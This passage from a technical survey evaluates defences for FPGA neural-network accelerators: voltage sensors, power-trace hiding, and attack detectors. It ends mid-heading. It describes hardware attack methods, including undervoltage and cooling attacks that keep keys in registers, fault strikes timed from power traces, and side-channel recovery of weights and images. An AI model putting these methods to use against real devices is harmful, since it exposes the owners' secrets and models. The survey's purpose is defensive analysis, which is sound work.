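The loop in the programmable ring oscillator, or PRO, has one fixed inverter and six delay cells: two with 4 inverters, two with 8 and two with 16. A multiplexer in each cell sends the signal through the inverters or past them. The loop can therefore contain 1 to 57 inverters, in steps of four, which gives 15 frequencies from 22 to 123 MHz on the team's Spartan-6 FPGA. The system clock provides the time reference for counting the oscillations.

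The reported overhead of 4.1% for the array of 36 oscillators counts lookup tables and flip-flops together. The sensors use 4,608 of 46,648 lookup tables, or about 10%. The 10% figure is more useful for an accelerator that already fills most of the lookup tables.

**Power faults.** The team first lowered the external supply voltage, and the frequency fell steadily with it, most strongly at the fastest settings. They then placed 524 power-wasting circuits on the chip next to an AES module and confirmed that the disturbance the sensors detected also made AES produce wrong ciphertexts. They tried the power-wasting circuits in three different places, and the array identified the correct row and half of the chip each time.

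The margins were small. In the first placement, the average relative drop in frequency was 0.2184 on the side with the power wasters and 0.2130 on the other. In the other two placements, the gaps were 3% and 6%. The power wasters were switched by hand and stayed on during the measurement, so the test supports using PRO against sustained voltage drops, but not against a glitch of a few cycles. Yao and colleagues list clock glitches among the faults PRO should detect, but did not test any.

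**Electromagnetic faults.** The team held a probe 1.5 mm above the chip and increased the strength of its pulses until AES made errors. They took 1,000 readings from each sensor with and without the pulses. Some oscillators shifted to a higher frequency. On others, the counter showed an impossible value of around 4 × 10⁷ MHz, presumably because the pulse had corrupted the counter or its readout. Both effects can reveal the attack, but an alarm triggered only by low counts would miss the first, and software that discards absurd readings as communication errors would miss the second.

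**Hiding.** The team changed the frequency of a single PRO at random every 2 ms while AES ran. One oscillator inside the chip had no significant effect on the power spectrum, so they connected it to an output pin, which takes much more energy to switch. They applied a standard leakage test to 50,000 AES power traces. The test splits the traces into groups and calculates a t-value, which is large when the groups' average power differs by more than chance would explain. Turning the PRO on sharply reduced the t-value.

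A lower t-value means that the test detected less leakage in those traces. Yao and colleagues did not try to recover the key with the PRO on, so the result does not show how many more traces an attacker would need. They acknowledge that an attacker could record the output pin along with the power and subtract the noise, though they expect this to require expensive equipment. A co-tenant could not do this without physical access to the pin. However, a co-tenant measures the voltage inside the chip, and the pin was chosen for its effect on the supply outside the chip. The experiment did not include an attacker's on-chip sensor, so protection against co-tenants is an extrapolation.

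The paper's strongest claim is that one design covers both side channels and faults. Its experiments support each function separately, but none ran random-frequency hiding and fault detection at the same time. The hiding test used one oscillator with a random frequency and an output pin, while the fault tests used an array whose normal frequencies were known.

Combining them looks possible. The controller selects the frequency, so it could compare each count with the normal value for that setting and ignore any window in which the setting changed. But the slow settings are less sensitive to voltage, so the system might be easiest to fault when hiding has selected a low frequency. The noise from the pin could also disturb the other sensors. Another arrangement would keep some oscillators for noise and others for sensing, but this would reduce the saving expected from a shared circuit.

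Yao and colleagues claim that their array can detect Trojans, but they did not test this by putting one on the chip. They name Trojans as a possible cause of power anomalies and cite earlier work that used a network of ring oscillators to find them. The array might detect a Trojan that draws a lot of power, but probably not one that only swaps two output scores.

The paper also reports no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, and it leaves the automatic response to future work. All the experiments used AES as the protected circuit. An accelerator with large, regular swings in power would be a harder test of the detector, and the AES leakage result is little evidence of how well the noise would hide a network's layers or weights.

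### Sensors grow old and get cold

A threshold that works on a new chip may not work a year later. Cetin and colleagues aged a Spartan-7 FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C, under heavy load and with the core supply 20% above normal. They took readings at 25 °C twelve times, the first before ageing began.

The ring oscillator slowed from 202.3 to 197 MHz, a fall of 2.6%. The TDC reading fell from 58.0 to 32.4 steps, or 44%. More than three quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours. The TDC's delay line is short, so a modest extra delay can remove a large share of the reading, and the larger percentage does not mean that its logic aged seventeen times faster. This sensitivity helps the TDC detect short voltage drops but also makes its baseline less stable.

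On the aged chip, an alarm that triggers when the TDC falls 15 steps below its original reading would always be on. The designer could let the sensor recalibrate, but an attacker might then lower the voltage slowly enough that each new value becomes the baseline. Cetin and colleagues recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed limits.

The built-in XADC's temperature reading rose from 30.5 to 36.5 °C over the first 14 hours, although this may partly reflect real heating of the chip. From the 36-hour measurement onwards, the XADC returned zero, which decodes to −273.15 °C. The researchers observed no alarm. An overheating alarm would not be expected to respond to a value that low, so a safe design also has to check whether a reading is physically possible.

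These conditions were much harsher than normal use, and the paper gives no conversion from test hours to years in service. Cetin and colleagues measured changes in the readings, but not whether more attacks went undetected. The results suggest that a fixed threshold is risky, but they do not show that an FPGA in normal use loses its protection after 535 hours.

Temperature is hard to correct for because it affects sensors on the same chip differently. In an experiment with 79 TDCs on an Artix-7 FPGA at temperatures from 0 to 80 °C, some sensors became faster as the chip warmed and others slower, depending on their location and wiring. A single correction for the whole chip would make some sensors less accurate, so each needs its own. Because placement matters, recompiling the accelerator may mean measuring them all again.

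### Attacks on detection and response

An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses deliberately. *GlitchSnipe*, *Chypnosis* and *Chypothermia* describe attacks on different parts of the chain, and all three assume access to the hardware.

Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2026) show in *GlitchSnipe* that a disturbance on the external supply can affect a chip unevenly, because the power distribution network passes some frequencies more readily to some regions than to others. They caused faults in particular places, including in AES circuits, by varying the supply at a single frequency. A working sensor can therefore register little of the disturbance that reaches the logic beside it.

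This complicates the use of PRO's location results. Those experiments created the voltage drop inside the chip, where distance from the source was a reasonable guide, but it may be a poor one when the disturbance comes through the board. Ring-oscillator counters also have difficulty detecting rapid, regular variation, because the higher and lower voltages largely cancel within one counting window. TDCs are better suited to this, and *GlitchSnipe* used a distributed set of them to map the effect. A defender could do the same before choosing where to put the sensors, but even minor changes in the design's placement altered its susceptibility.

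*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues, 2025) mainly attacks the response to a sensor alarm. The attack quickly lowers the supply voltage to a level at which transistors no longer switch but registers and memories keep their contents. The clock stops, and the attacker has time to read the stored data with a laser or a radio-frequency measurement. This is a static side channel, since it reads data at rest instead of measuring changes in power during a computation. Masking does not remove the danger, because an attacker may be able to read all the shares from the same frozen state.

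In tests on AMD chips, the PLL's lock signal detected that the clock had stopped, but the circuit could not then overwrite the secret register because doing so required a clock edge. A buffer-chain monitor detected the stop as well, but its response also failed to overwrite the data. The built-in voltage converter raised its alarm when the voltage took about 400 µs to fall, but missed a drop that took 80 µs.

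Ruhr University Bochum (2025), which took part in the work, reported that the researchers also bypassed the alert handler in FPGA versions of OpenTitan, an open security-chip design. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists the company's PolarFire SoC as affected. AMD believes its Kintex-7 and Artix-7 families are affected and was still investigating a dozen other product families when it last revised its bulletin in December 2025.

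The proposed repair combines a buffer-chain monitor with asynchronous clearing, so neither detection nor response depends on the clock. AMD reports in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that the researchers verified this experimentally. AMD recommends the repair to customers who consider the attack relevant, but says it has not itself confirmed the protection.

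The repair protects some of a neural-network accelerator's secrets better than others. Flip-flops have reset inputs, but a reset signal generally does not erase the contents of memory blocks. Mitard and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which the chip's response cleared the flip-flops but left the memory intact, and they suggest encrypting the memory. An accelerator that stores weights in on-chip memory could likewise encrypt them and clear only the key, though it would have to decrypt the weights continuously as it used them. The key is also a more practical target than the weights, because scanning a single flip-flop took about 35 minutes in the team's laser experiment, and reading millions of weights this way would be very slow.

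Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, then attacked the repaired design by cooling it. On many modern chips, logic slows down in the cold, including the logic in the buffer chain. They set a Spartan-7 board's temperature alarm to −40 °C and cooled its surroundings to −36 °C, so the alarm stayed off. When they dropped the voltage, the clock stopped before the slowed monitor could detect the drop, so the AES key remained in its registers. At room temperature, the same monitor had detected the drop and erased the key.

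Much stronger cooling, with liquid nitrogen, also disabled clocks and built-in sensors on three FPGA platforms. On one, the voltage and temperature readings froze at their last values. On another, the PLL's output clock stopped and the lock signal did not indicate this. A sensor can therefore stop running while its reading still looks normal, so a health check should confirm that new readings keep arriving.

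To protect the buffer chain from moderate cold, the team surrounded it with 1,500 small ring oscillators that act as a heater and switch on when the chip falls below −29 °C. In the chamber, the heater warmed the chip from −29 to −22.5 °C, enough for the monitor to work again. It used about 4,500 lookup tables and raised the core's power from roughly 30 to 323 mW while it was on.

This repair relies on the XADC to measure low temperatures correctly. If its reading were stuck at room temperature, the heater would stay off. On chips whose logic becomes faster in the cold, an attacker might heat the device instead, and a heater would not help. Asynchronous clearing removes the dependence on a clock, but the alarm still passes through circuits whose delay varies with temperature, voltage and age.

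It also does not protect against a brief glitch that corrupts a multiplication while the clock keeps running. Clearing a key after such a glitch might protect confidentiality, but the accelerator would still output the wrong classification unless another check caught it. A tamper-detecting enclosure could stop a physical attacker from reaching the supply to disturb or measure it. Mitard and colleagues suggest this as an external defence, along with routing the core supply through the inner layers of the board, but neither measure affects a co-tenant.

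### Sensors that the screening rules forbid

On a shared FPGA, the rules meant to stop attackers also apply to the defender's circuits. A PRO has all the features of the suspicious loops that Gnad and colleagues' checker looks for, and a TDC breaks their timing rule. The heater for the buffer chain is even more likely to be flagged, since it consists of 1,500 oscillators with a common purpose and probably a common switch. Yao and colleagues caused faults with only 524 ring oscillators, which they used as power wasters. The boards differ, so the heater would not necessarily cause faults elsewhere, but a scanner cannot distinguish the two uses by counting loops.

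*DeepStrike* (2021), an attack on neural-network accelerators in cloud FPGAs, shows how unevenly a ban can work. Its power-wasting circuit passes the design-rule check because it has latches in the loop. A defender could disguise a sensor in the same way, but security would then depend on honest customers getting round the operator's rules, and a better scanner would reject both the sensor and the attack circuit.

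An operator could instead approve a particular sensor design and let tenants include it unchanged. This approach might work for a heater or a noise generator with a strict power limit. It does not work well for a TDC, because a tenant who receives the readings can measure the neighbours' activity just as accurately with an approved circuit as with an unapproved one.

Provider-owned sensors are a better answer to that problem. The provider would place them in its own part of the FPGA and in reserved positions inside each tenant's region, keep the raw readings, and send the tenant only an alarm. Tenants would no longer need forbidden circuits, and an attacker would not get a detailed power trace. The sensors could also trigger the kind of shut-off that Provelengios and colleagues demonstrated. AWS keeps the built-in SYSMON out of customers' designs, which is consistent with this arrangement,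 although AWS does not promise tenants an alarm in its public rules.

The reserved positions are important because sensors confined to the provider's own region may miss the local voltage drop that affects an accelerator, as the PRO and *GlitchSnipe* experiments suggest in different ways. But a fixed grid of sensors takes space from every tenant and may interrupt the regular layout of a large accelerator. The provider also does not know the accelerator's normal power pattern, so the tenant would have to supply a profile or accept a looser threshold. A malicious tenant could submit a false profile to make an attack look normal.

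Even a one-bit alarm leaks some information, because a tenant could in principle raise its own power consumption to just below the threshold and then watch for alarms caused by a neighbour's activity. Reporting alarms with a delay, or only to the tenant whose circuit was affected, would limit this leak but could slow the response. The provider's own controller could act immediately and report afterwards which inferences the tenant should discard.

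Provider ownership therefore resolves most of the conflict between screening and voltage sensing, as long as the tenants trust the provider. It helps less with hiding. A provider could run noise generators around a tenant's accelerator, as in the active fences proposal, but the noise would use power and increase the voltage variation that the provider's own sensors have to tolerate. On an unshared device, no screening rule prevents the owner from using PROs, TDCs or heaters, but the owner must instead defend against a physical attacker, who can cool the sensors and control their power supply.

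## Hiding the power trace and using it to detect attacks

An attacker who only measures power leaves no disturbance for a sensor to detect. The defender can instead make the measurements less informative, which is called hiding. The defender can also use the power trace to detect other attacks, because an inference under attack may draw power differently from a normal one. A designer who wants both benefits has to obscure the trace from the attacker while keeping it readable for the detector.

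### How hiding works

The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the variation in power that depends on the secret with the variation that doesn't:

SNR = Var(signal) / Var(noise)

In correlation power analysis, noise weakens the match between the measurements and the attacker's predictions. If a correct guess would reach a correlation of ρ₀ without noise, the attacker observes

ρ = ρ₀ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

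and the number of traces needed grows roughly as 1/ρ². When the SNR is small, that number is inversely proportional to it. To make the attacker collect 100 times as many traces, the defender needs noise with about ten times the amplitude, because variance is the square of amplitude. This is why strong protection by noise uses a lot of power.

The defender can also shrink the signal. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* gives dual-rail encoding as an example of a gate-level defence. Each bit travels on two wires, and exactly one of them switches regardless of the bit's value. On an FPGA the two wires usually differ in length, so some signal remains.

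Hiding can also work by varying when operations happen. If a circuit shuffles the order of n multiplications, the one the attacker targets falls at a given moment in only one run out of n. The correlation at that moment falls by a factor of n, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of n². An attacker who adds up the power over all n moments needs only about n times as many traces as without shuffling. Suppose a neuron sums 576 products. On a processor that computes them one at a time, each product could fall at any of 576 moments, but an accelerator with 64 multipliers finishes in nine steps, so each product has only nine possible moments. The 63 products computed alongside it do add some noise.

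How much hiding the power trace helps depends on how often the attacker can repeat the measurement. A model's weights stay the same for millions of inferences, so an attacker can average away a lot of noise, whereas a user's image may pass through the accelerator only once. The same noise can therefore protect inputs well and weights poorly. The architecture is harder to hide than either, because the boundaries between layers may be visible in a single trace.

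### Fences, jitter and calculated noise

Many of the measured results for hiding come from AES. An active fence is an array of ring oscillators that a sensor switches on and off to keep the voltage nearly level. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) cites a fence that raised the number of traces needed to recover an AES key to about 300,000, or 167 times the unprotected number. The fence doubled the FPGA area and raised power consumption by 50%. The paper also cites a circuit that randomly shifts the clock, which raised the number of traces needed to as many as 800,000, or 100 times the unprotected number, and used only 321 lookup tables.

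The multipliers are a poor way to compare the two defences because the experiments had different baselines. Working back from the multipliers, we find that attacks broke the unprotected AES circuit after about 1,800 traces in one experiment and 8,000 in the other. The hardware overhead of shuffling is even harder to estimate. The closest figures are for two masked accelerators, which used 8,000 lookup tables without shuffling and 9,818 with it, but the larger design also had a new type of adder.

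Attacks on neural networks may not follow the AES pattern. Yan and colleagues defend NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, against an attacker who feeds a TDC trace into a neural network that outputs the victim's list of layers. They argue that random clock shifts do little against this attacker, because convolutional networks can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in time.

AIAShield adapts a method used to attack image classifiers, in which a small, calculated change to a picture makes the classifier fail. Here the defender changes the power trace to mislead the neural network that the attacker uses to analyse it. The defender trains a stand-in for that network on traces from an identical board, then calculates when a lower voltage would mislead the stand-in most. During inference, a bank of 2,048 ring oscillators switches on at those times to lower the voltage. The oscillators cannot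 raise the voltage, so they stay off when the calculation calls for a higher reading.

AIAShield can either maximise the attacker's errors or lead the attacker to a decoy. For the decoy, the defender searches for an architecture with poor accuracy and calculates noise that makes the attacker's network output that architecture. The team tested this with 200 random networks on each of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The layer error rate in the table is the number of edits needed to turn the recovered list of layers into the true one, divided by the length of the true list. The last two columns give the accuracy of the recovered architecture after the attacker trains it. The victims' own networks averaged 95.4% on MNIST and 60.3% on CIFAR-10.

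| Noise | Layer error rate, MNIST | Layer error rate, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of recovered design, MNIST | Accuracy of recovered design, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.6% | 37.1% | 96.1% | 51.8% |
| Noisy sine wave | 73.3% | 74.9% | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| Sensor-controlled, like an active fence | 98.3% | 74.3% | 97.3% | 51.5% |
| AIAShield decoy | 98.1% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 42.9% |

The fence-like noise concealed the true architecture about as well as AIAShield did. The decoy's advantage is that it leaves the attacker with a worse network, which matters on CIFAR-10 but hardly on MNIST, where even a poor architecture does well. In the other mode, which maximises errors, a single set of 64 oscillators placed far from the attacker's sensor produced error rates of 76% and 81% on the two datasets.

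AIAShield uses 8,251 lookup tables, equal to 10.1% of the number in the accelerator. This share is small mainly because NVDLA is large. The PRO array uses 4,608 lookup tables. These figures measure area, but the main overhead of running so many oscillators is probably power.

The biggest doubt about AIAShield is whether it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Yan and colleagues tried four other attacking networks, including a transformer, and the recovered CIFAR-10 designs still reached only 45 to 50%. But they don't describe an attacker who retrained on traces containing the noise. The defender calculates one noise schedule for each protected model and uses it for every input, although *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* calls the noise input-dependent and therefore harder to learn. An attacker could run the published defence on known models,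 collect noisy traces and train on those.

### Random skipping and what Double Strike broke

Randomness helps only if the attacker cannot see which random choices the circuit made. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) show this in *Double Strike* by attacking MACPruning, a defence that randomly skips some multiplications in a network's first layer. MACPruning always processes the pixels that matter most, to preserve accuracy, and skips each of the others with a set probability. The trace therefore varies in length from run to run, and the attacker does not know which products are in the running sum.

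The weakness is that the program takes different paths for important pixels, unimportant pixels it processes and unimportant pixels it skips, and each path leaves a recognisable pattern in the power trace. Casalino and colleagues matched these patterns to work out which pixels the program had used. They then joined the important pieces of the traces into new traces of equal length and ran ordinary correlation power analysis on them.

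The target was a small network with five neurons in its first layer, running on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. With 50,000 traces from the protected network, the standard attack recovered 3 of the 25 important weights tested, and the new method recovered 24. The new method also recovered all ten unimportant weights tested, because the processor leaked information about them while handling the next pixel. Its total of 34 out of 35 weights matched what the standard attack recovered from the unprotected network, so the defence had almost no effect against the new method.

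Two conditions favoured the attack. The researchers tested each weight assuming that the attacker already knew the earlier ones, and they wrote their own version of MACPruning because its inventors had not released the code. Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the visible branches would not be enough, since processing and skipping a pixel would still draw different amounts of power.

The experiment does not show that the same attack works on an FPGA, where many multiplications overlap and individual patterns are harder to separate. The weakness could still carry over, because MACPruning randomises only the unimportant pixels, so the valuable weights always appear in the same order. Shuffling all the products with equal probability would avoid this particular weakness.

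### Recovering ImageNet inputs from one convolution layer

Earlier attacks with on-chip TDCs recovered small greyscale images. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks*, Etim, Erol and Szefer report the first use of such a sensor to reconstruct full-size colour photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The victim circuit was a single filter from the first convolution layer, and the PYNQ-Z2 board held only this circuit and the attacker's sensor.

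The attack relies on Hamming weight, the number of ones in a binary value. A pixel with more ones tends to cause more switching in the multiplier and a larger voltage drop. The researchers amplified this effect in the victim circuit and ran it at 25 MHz. The sensor's buffer held only half an image, so the victim had to process each image twice. Collecting the three colour channels took about 33 minutes per image, but nearly all of that time went to data transfer, which a faster connection would shorten.

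The colour pictures make the recovery look better than it measured. When the attacker had only a combined trace for all three colours, another neural network added the colour afterwards. This lowered the average similarity to the original by 0.04 dB on one standard measure and did not change it on another, so the colour was essentially invented. Only an attacker who could measure red, green and blue separately recovered real colour information.

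The team also trained classifiers to recognise an image from its Hamming weights. In software, with perfect Hamming weights for 50,000 images, the classifiers were right 59 to 74% of the time. With real traces from nine images, each of the six high-contrast images was classified correctly by at least one of the seven models, but no model correctly classified any of the three low-contrast images. Even for those six high-contrast images, only 16 of the 42 predictions were correct, and a real attacker would not know which ones to believe.

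The experiment shows that a first layer can leak the content of a complex photograph when conditions favour the attacker. A complete accelerator running at 100 to 300 MHz would give the sensor fewer readings per pixel and mix in the power drawn by other filters and layers. Hiding should be fairly effective here, because an attacker who needs two runs of the same image has little chance to average out noise.

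Etim, Erol and Szefer instead tried a defence that needs no noise generator. It replaces each pixel value with another that has a different Hamming weight, within a fixed limit on the change in brightness. With a limit of 30 brightness levels out of 255, the accuracy of the victim's VGG-19 network fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while that of the attacker's VGG-19 classifier fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. At the largest limit, 90 levels, retraining the attacker on altered images recovered part of its lost accuracy, raising one transformer from 45.5% to 56.5%.

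This trade-off is poor because the substitution rule chooses the largest brightness change for each unit of change in Hamming weight. A pixel's brightness therefore changes by about 29 levels on average, while its Hamming weight changes by only one. A better rule would choose the largest change in Hamming weight for each unit of change in brightness. For example, changing 127 to 128 is invisible to a viewer but reduces the Hamming weight from seven to one. An attacker could still learn any fixed substitution, so the victim would need to vary it at random.

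### Does hiding also hinder faults?

A fault attacker may need the power trace too. In *DeepStrike*, the attacker used TDC readings to decide when to cause short voltage drops. The victim was LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, running on a PYNQ-Z1 board with 96.17% accuracy. Different layers produced distinguishable readings, with quiet gaps between them. After learning this pattern, the attacker only had to detect the start of an inference, and a stored schedule set the timing of the voltage drops.

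The second convolution layer was the most sensitive, with accuracy falling by up to 14% after 4,500 strikes of 10 ns each. Strikes of the same intensity at random moments reduced accuracy less. The difference is what a defender could gain by concealing the layers.

The gain may be hard to obtain, because power rises sharply when an inference starts. Noise strong enough to hide a single weight could still leave that rise visible, and one correct detection reveals the timing of every later layer. A fence that keeps power consumption level even while the accelerator is idle would work better, as would random pauses between layers, but the fence uses power all the time and the pauses slow each inference.

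Even hiding the power trace perfectly would only make the strikes less precise. An attacker who cannot see the trace can still strike at random, strike throughout the inference or try to crash the board. In a separate test on the FPGA's built-in multipliers, one clock cycle of attack from 24,000 power-wasting cells made almost every result wrong. Hiding the trace may therefore help protect one sensitive layer but not keep the service available.

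It could still help a voltage sensor indirectly. If poor timing forces the attacker to strike more often, the sensor has more chances to detect an attack. But the noise may also require a looser alarm threshold. None of the experiments described here measured which effect is larger.

Noise generators can also make faults easier to cause. *DeepStrike* notes that a real attack needs fewer power-wasting cells than the multiplier test, because the victim's other circuits already lower the voltage. Hundreds or thousands of noise oscillators would lower it further. AIAShield has 2,048 of them, while Yao and colleagues made AES fail with 524 power-wasting circuits on another board. A designer should check the accelerator's timing with all the oscillators on, although the comparison does not prove that AIAShield causes faults.

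An active fence might do better because it could switch off some of its own oscillators when an attacker causes a voltage drop. This could partly compensate for a slow drop, but a 10 ns strike would probably end before the sensor and controller had reacted. Random clock shifts also have mixed effects. Longer clock periods give signals more time to arrive and shorter ones give them less, but both make it harder to hit a chosen operation.

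### Detecting attacks from the trace

*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) presents UniGuard, which uses the power trace for defence. UniGuard places a TDC beside NVDLA on a ZC706 board and records a trace of each inference. A neural network then classifies the trace as normal or as one of three attacks. The first is an adversarial input, an image altered to cause a wrong answer. The second is a backdoor, a hidden response trained into the monitored network, such as always choosing one class when a small pattern appears. The third is query-based extraction, in which the attacker sends many inputs and uses the answers to train a copy of the network.

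All three attacks work through the model or its inputs. UniGuard was not tested on physical faults or on hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits rather than backdoors in the weights. "Unified" in its title therefore refers to a different set of attacks from the one that matters most here.

The team trained the detector with traces from 400 random networks for MNIST digits. They kept 10% of the traces for testing.

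| Class | Four separate classes | Adversarial and extraction merged | Attack methods absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.4% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Adversarial | 68.6% | 92.1% | 62.6% (with extraction) |
| Query-based extraction | 92.0% | 92.1% | 62.6% (with adversarial) |
| Backdoor | 94.1% | 94.1% | 83.1% |
| Overall | 87.9% | 94.0% | not given |

The detector's headline accuracy of 94.0% comes from merging two classes that it often confused. Yan and colleagues justify the merger by noting that some extraction attacks use adversarial methods to create their queries. The merger matters little for an alarm, since either label would trigger it.

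False alarms matter more. The detector recognised 97.4% of normal traces, so it would raise 26 false alarms per 1,000 normal inferences, or about 47 a minute for a camera processing 30 images a second. If one inference in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught it, 26 of every 27 alarms would still be false. The false-alarm rate was higher in the test with new attack methods, at 44 per 1,000. An operator could require several alarms in a row, which would help against a long series of extraction queries but not against a single altered image.

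The attacks in training may also have been easy to recognise. Some extraction queries used photographs of objects, which contain far more grey pixels than a digit on a black background. One adversarial method could change every pixel by 0.5, half the brightness range if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The detector may partly have learned to recognise unusual images, in which case a harmless but unusual input would also trigger an alarm. The team tested an attacker who adjusted inputs to avoid detection, and the attacker failed even after 65,536 queries. However, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a tight limit.

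Accuracy also fell, to between 41.0% and 48.2%, when the TDC sensor was placed in three other positions. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to between 70.1% and 91.2%. A designer who recompiles the accelerator may therefore have to retrain the detector. The reported area is small, at 1,051 lookup tables and 1,505 flip-flops, but the classifier ran on a server with a powerful graphics card.

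Power-based Trojan detection similarly compares the power consumption of the design under test with that of a trusted version. This should reveal a Trojan that drains the battery or drives many wires, but it may miss a small one. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* changed power consumption by at most 9 mW. At 1.0 V, this is 9 mA, which would lower the voltage by 18 microvolts across the 2 milliohms in the earlier example. The TDC tested by Moini and colleagues would need a change of roughly 0.5 mV, about 25 times as much, to move its reading by one step. Averaging many traces can reveal smaller differences, but temperature and variation between chips also affect the measurements. A supply-chain attacker may also have altered the version the defender trusts.

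*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats leakage as both a risk and a source of information for the defender. Meyers presents attacks that reconstruct images and sound from on-chip voltage measurements, and also describes networks trained so that their power consumption reveals the output label. Such a network needs no malicious circuit, so inspecting the hardware would not find the problem, but hiding the trace might make the label harder to read.

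Meyers uses on-chip voltage sensors to detect hardware faults and inputs unlike the training data while the accelerator runs. This is closer than UniGuard to a detector for physical faults, although the fault-detection work is on binary neural networks, whose values have only two levels. Meyers also identifies a model remotely by its power fingerprint, which could help a defender check that the right model is running or help an attacker find out which model a victim has chosen.

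### When noise blinds the detector

A detector that relies on small differences in power needs the same high signal-to-noise ratio as an eavesdropper. If the defender adds noise to hide the weights, an adversarial input or a small Trojan also becomes harder to detect. Large voltage drops would remain visible at higher noise levels, so the noise interferes less with a simple fault sensor than with a detector like UniGuard.

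The defender generated the noise and can subtract it, which gives an advantage over the attacker if the subtraction is accurate. Suppose the natural noise has a variance of 1 and the defender adds noise with a variance of 99. The attacker's SNR falls by a factor of 100. If the defender can predict the added noise to within 10% of its amplitude, the remainder after subtraction has a variance of about 1, and the detector's SNR only halves. With an error of 30%, the remainder has a variance of nearly 9 and the detector's SNR falls tenfold.

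AIAShield gives some idea of how hard it is to predict the noise accurately. The voltage drops too far when the oscillators switch on and rises too far when they switch off, by an amount that depends on their earlier activity. Yan and colleagues therefore had to measure sequences of noise, correct the settings and measure again until the error was acceptable. They averaged ten TDC readings for each of 321 noise levels. Their calibration shows that a defender can control the noise fairly well, but not how well a detector would work after subtracting the noise.

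The calibration could also go out of date, because TDC readings drift with age and temperature. A prediction made for a new chip at room temperature might leave much more noise a year later. Subtraction also fails if the noise pushes the sensor beyond its range, because the missing part of the reading cannot be recovered. The power-wasting oscillators used by Moini and colleagues pushed their TDC out of range in this way.

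The noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker. If AIAShield follows the same schedule for every inference of a model, an attacker who learns the schedule can subtract the noise too. Fresh random noise for each inference avoids this, but the detector then needs the random seed or a record of the oscillator settings. Anyone who steals either one can also subtract the noise, and a Trojan with access to them could pass them to a co-tenant.

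An active fence switches on more oscillators when the accelerator draws less power, so the record of its control signal is roughly an inverted copy of the accelerator's power trace. A detector could use this record directly, without subtraction, but the designer would have to protect it as carefully as the original trace.

Shuffling and random clock shifts may be easier to combine with detection. If the detector is given the order of the operations, it can put the parts of the trace back in their usual sequence, and if it is given the clock, it can line them up in time. The result would not be perfect, because each operation still has some effect on the voltage during the next, but the detector does not have to predict the analogue effect of thousands of oscillators.

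Another option is to switch the noise off for occasional test inferences with public inputs, giving the detector a clean trace to check for ageing or a Trojan. However, attackers who recover weights by power analysis usually need known inputs, which the tests would provide. The tests would also miss a Trojan triggered only by a private input and any fault that occurs between tests.

AIAShield and UniGuard would be well suited to a joint experiment. Xiaobei Yan and Tianwei Zhang worked on both, and both use NVDLA at 10 MHz on a ZC706 board with a TDC at 150 MHz. Neither paper reports running the two together. A useful test would measure the attacker's error rate and the detector's false alarms under the same noise, with and without subtraction, and then repeat the measurements at another temperature.

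On a shared FPGA, if the provider runs the sensors and the tenant runs the noise generator, the provider's detector needs the tenant's random seed, because without it the provider sees only the noisy trace. Sharing the seed removes the tenant's protection against the provider. A tenant who already trusts the provider loses little by sharing it, but one who uses hiding partly to protect against the provider has to choose between secrecy and monitoring.

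## Repeated computation, checksums and protected weights

The defences described so far measure the chip's voltage, clock or power. A designer can also check the numbers that the accelerator computes. This kind of check works the same way whether a voltage drop, a clock glitch or an electromagnetic pulse caused the error, as long as the error affects the numbers being checked. It does nothing against eavesdropping, because an attacker who only measures power doesn't change any of the numbers.

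### Computing the answer more than once

The simplest check runs each inference twice on the same circuit and compares the results. It needs little extra hardware but halves the speed. Running two copies of the circuit side by side keeps the speed but doubles the area, which rules it out for an accelerator that already fills more than half the chip. With three copies, a majority vote can correct an error as well as detect it. In *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), Hari, Sullivan and colleagues put the overhead of full duplication at 100% and call it prohibitive.

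Comparison misses any error that every copy makes, which is called a common-mode failure. This is a danger on an FPGA because the copies share a power distribution network. If the design software places and wires two copies differently, a voltage drop will probably make different paths fail, and the outputs will disagree. The copies are more likely to fail alike if the slowest path lies inside the chip's built-in multipliers, which all have the same layout. Voting can then make things worse, because two copies with the same wrong answer outvote the correct one. A Trojan in the design can also cause a common-mode failure, because every copy contains it.

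Running the computation twice in sequence keeps a single short glitch from hitting both runs, but an attacker can glitch the second run at the same point as the first. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepNcode* that precise double faults have already defeated duplication in cryptography. Adding a random delay before the second run or changing its order of operations makes this attack harder.

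A designer can also duplicate only part of the network. *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2021) copies selected neurons and their weights, then adds neurons that subtract each copy from its original. The subtraction runs in both directions because the network's activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the original neuron gives 39 and the copy gives 47, one difference is 8 and the other becomes 0. The sum of the two differences passes through the remaining layers to the output, where any nonzero value reveals an error. The network needs no retraining.

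The team tested this on a Xilinx Virtex-7 with a small digit classifier. Protecting 20% of the weights in each of the first two layers and 60% in the last took over 60% less time than running a complete second model. But the faults came from an abstract model that changes a chosen share of the weights, so the experiment does not show how the method performs under a real glitch. The method also leaves the unprotected neurons unchecked.

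### Checking a layer with one extra sum

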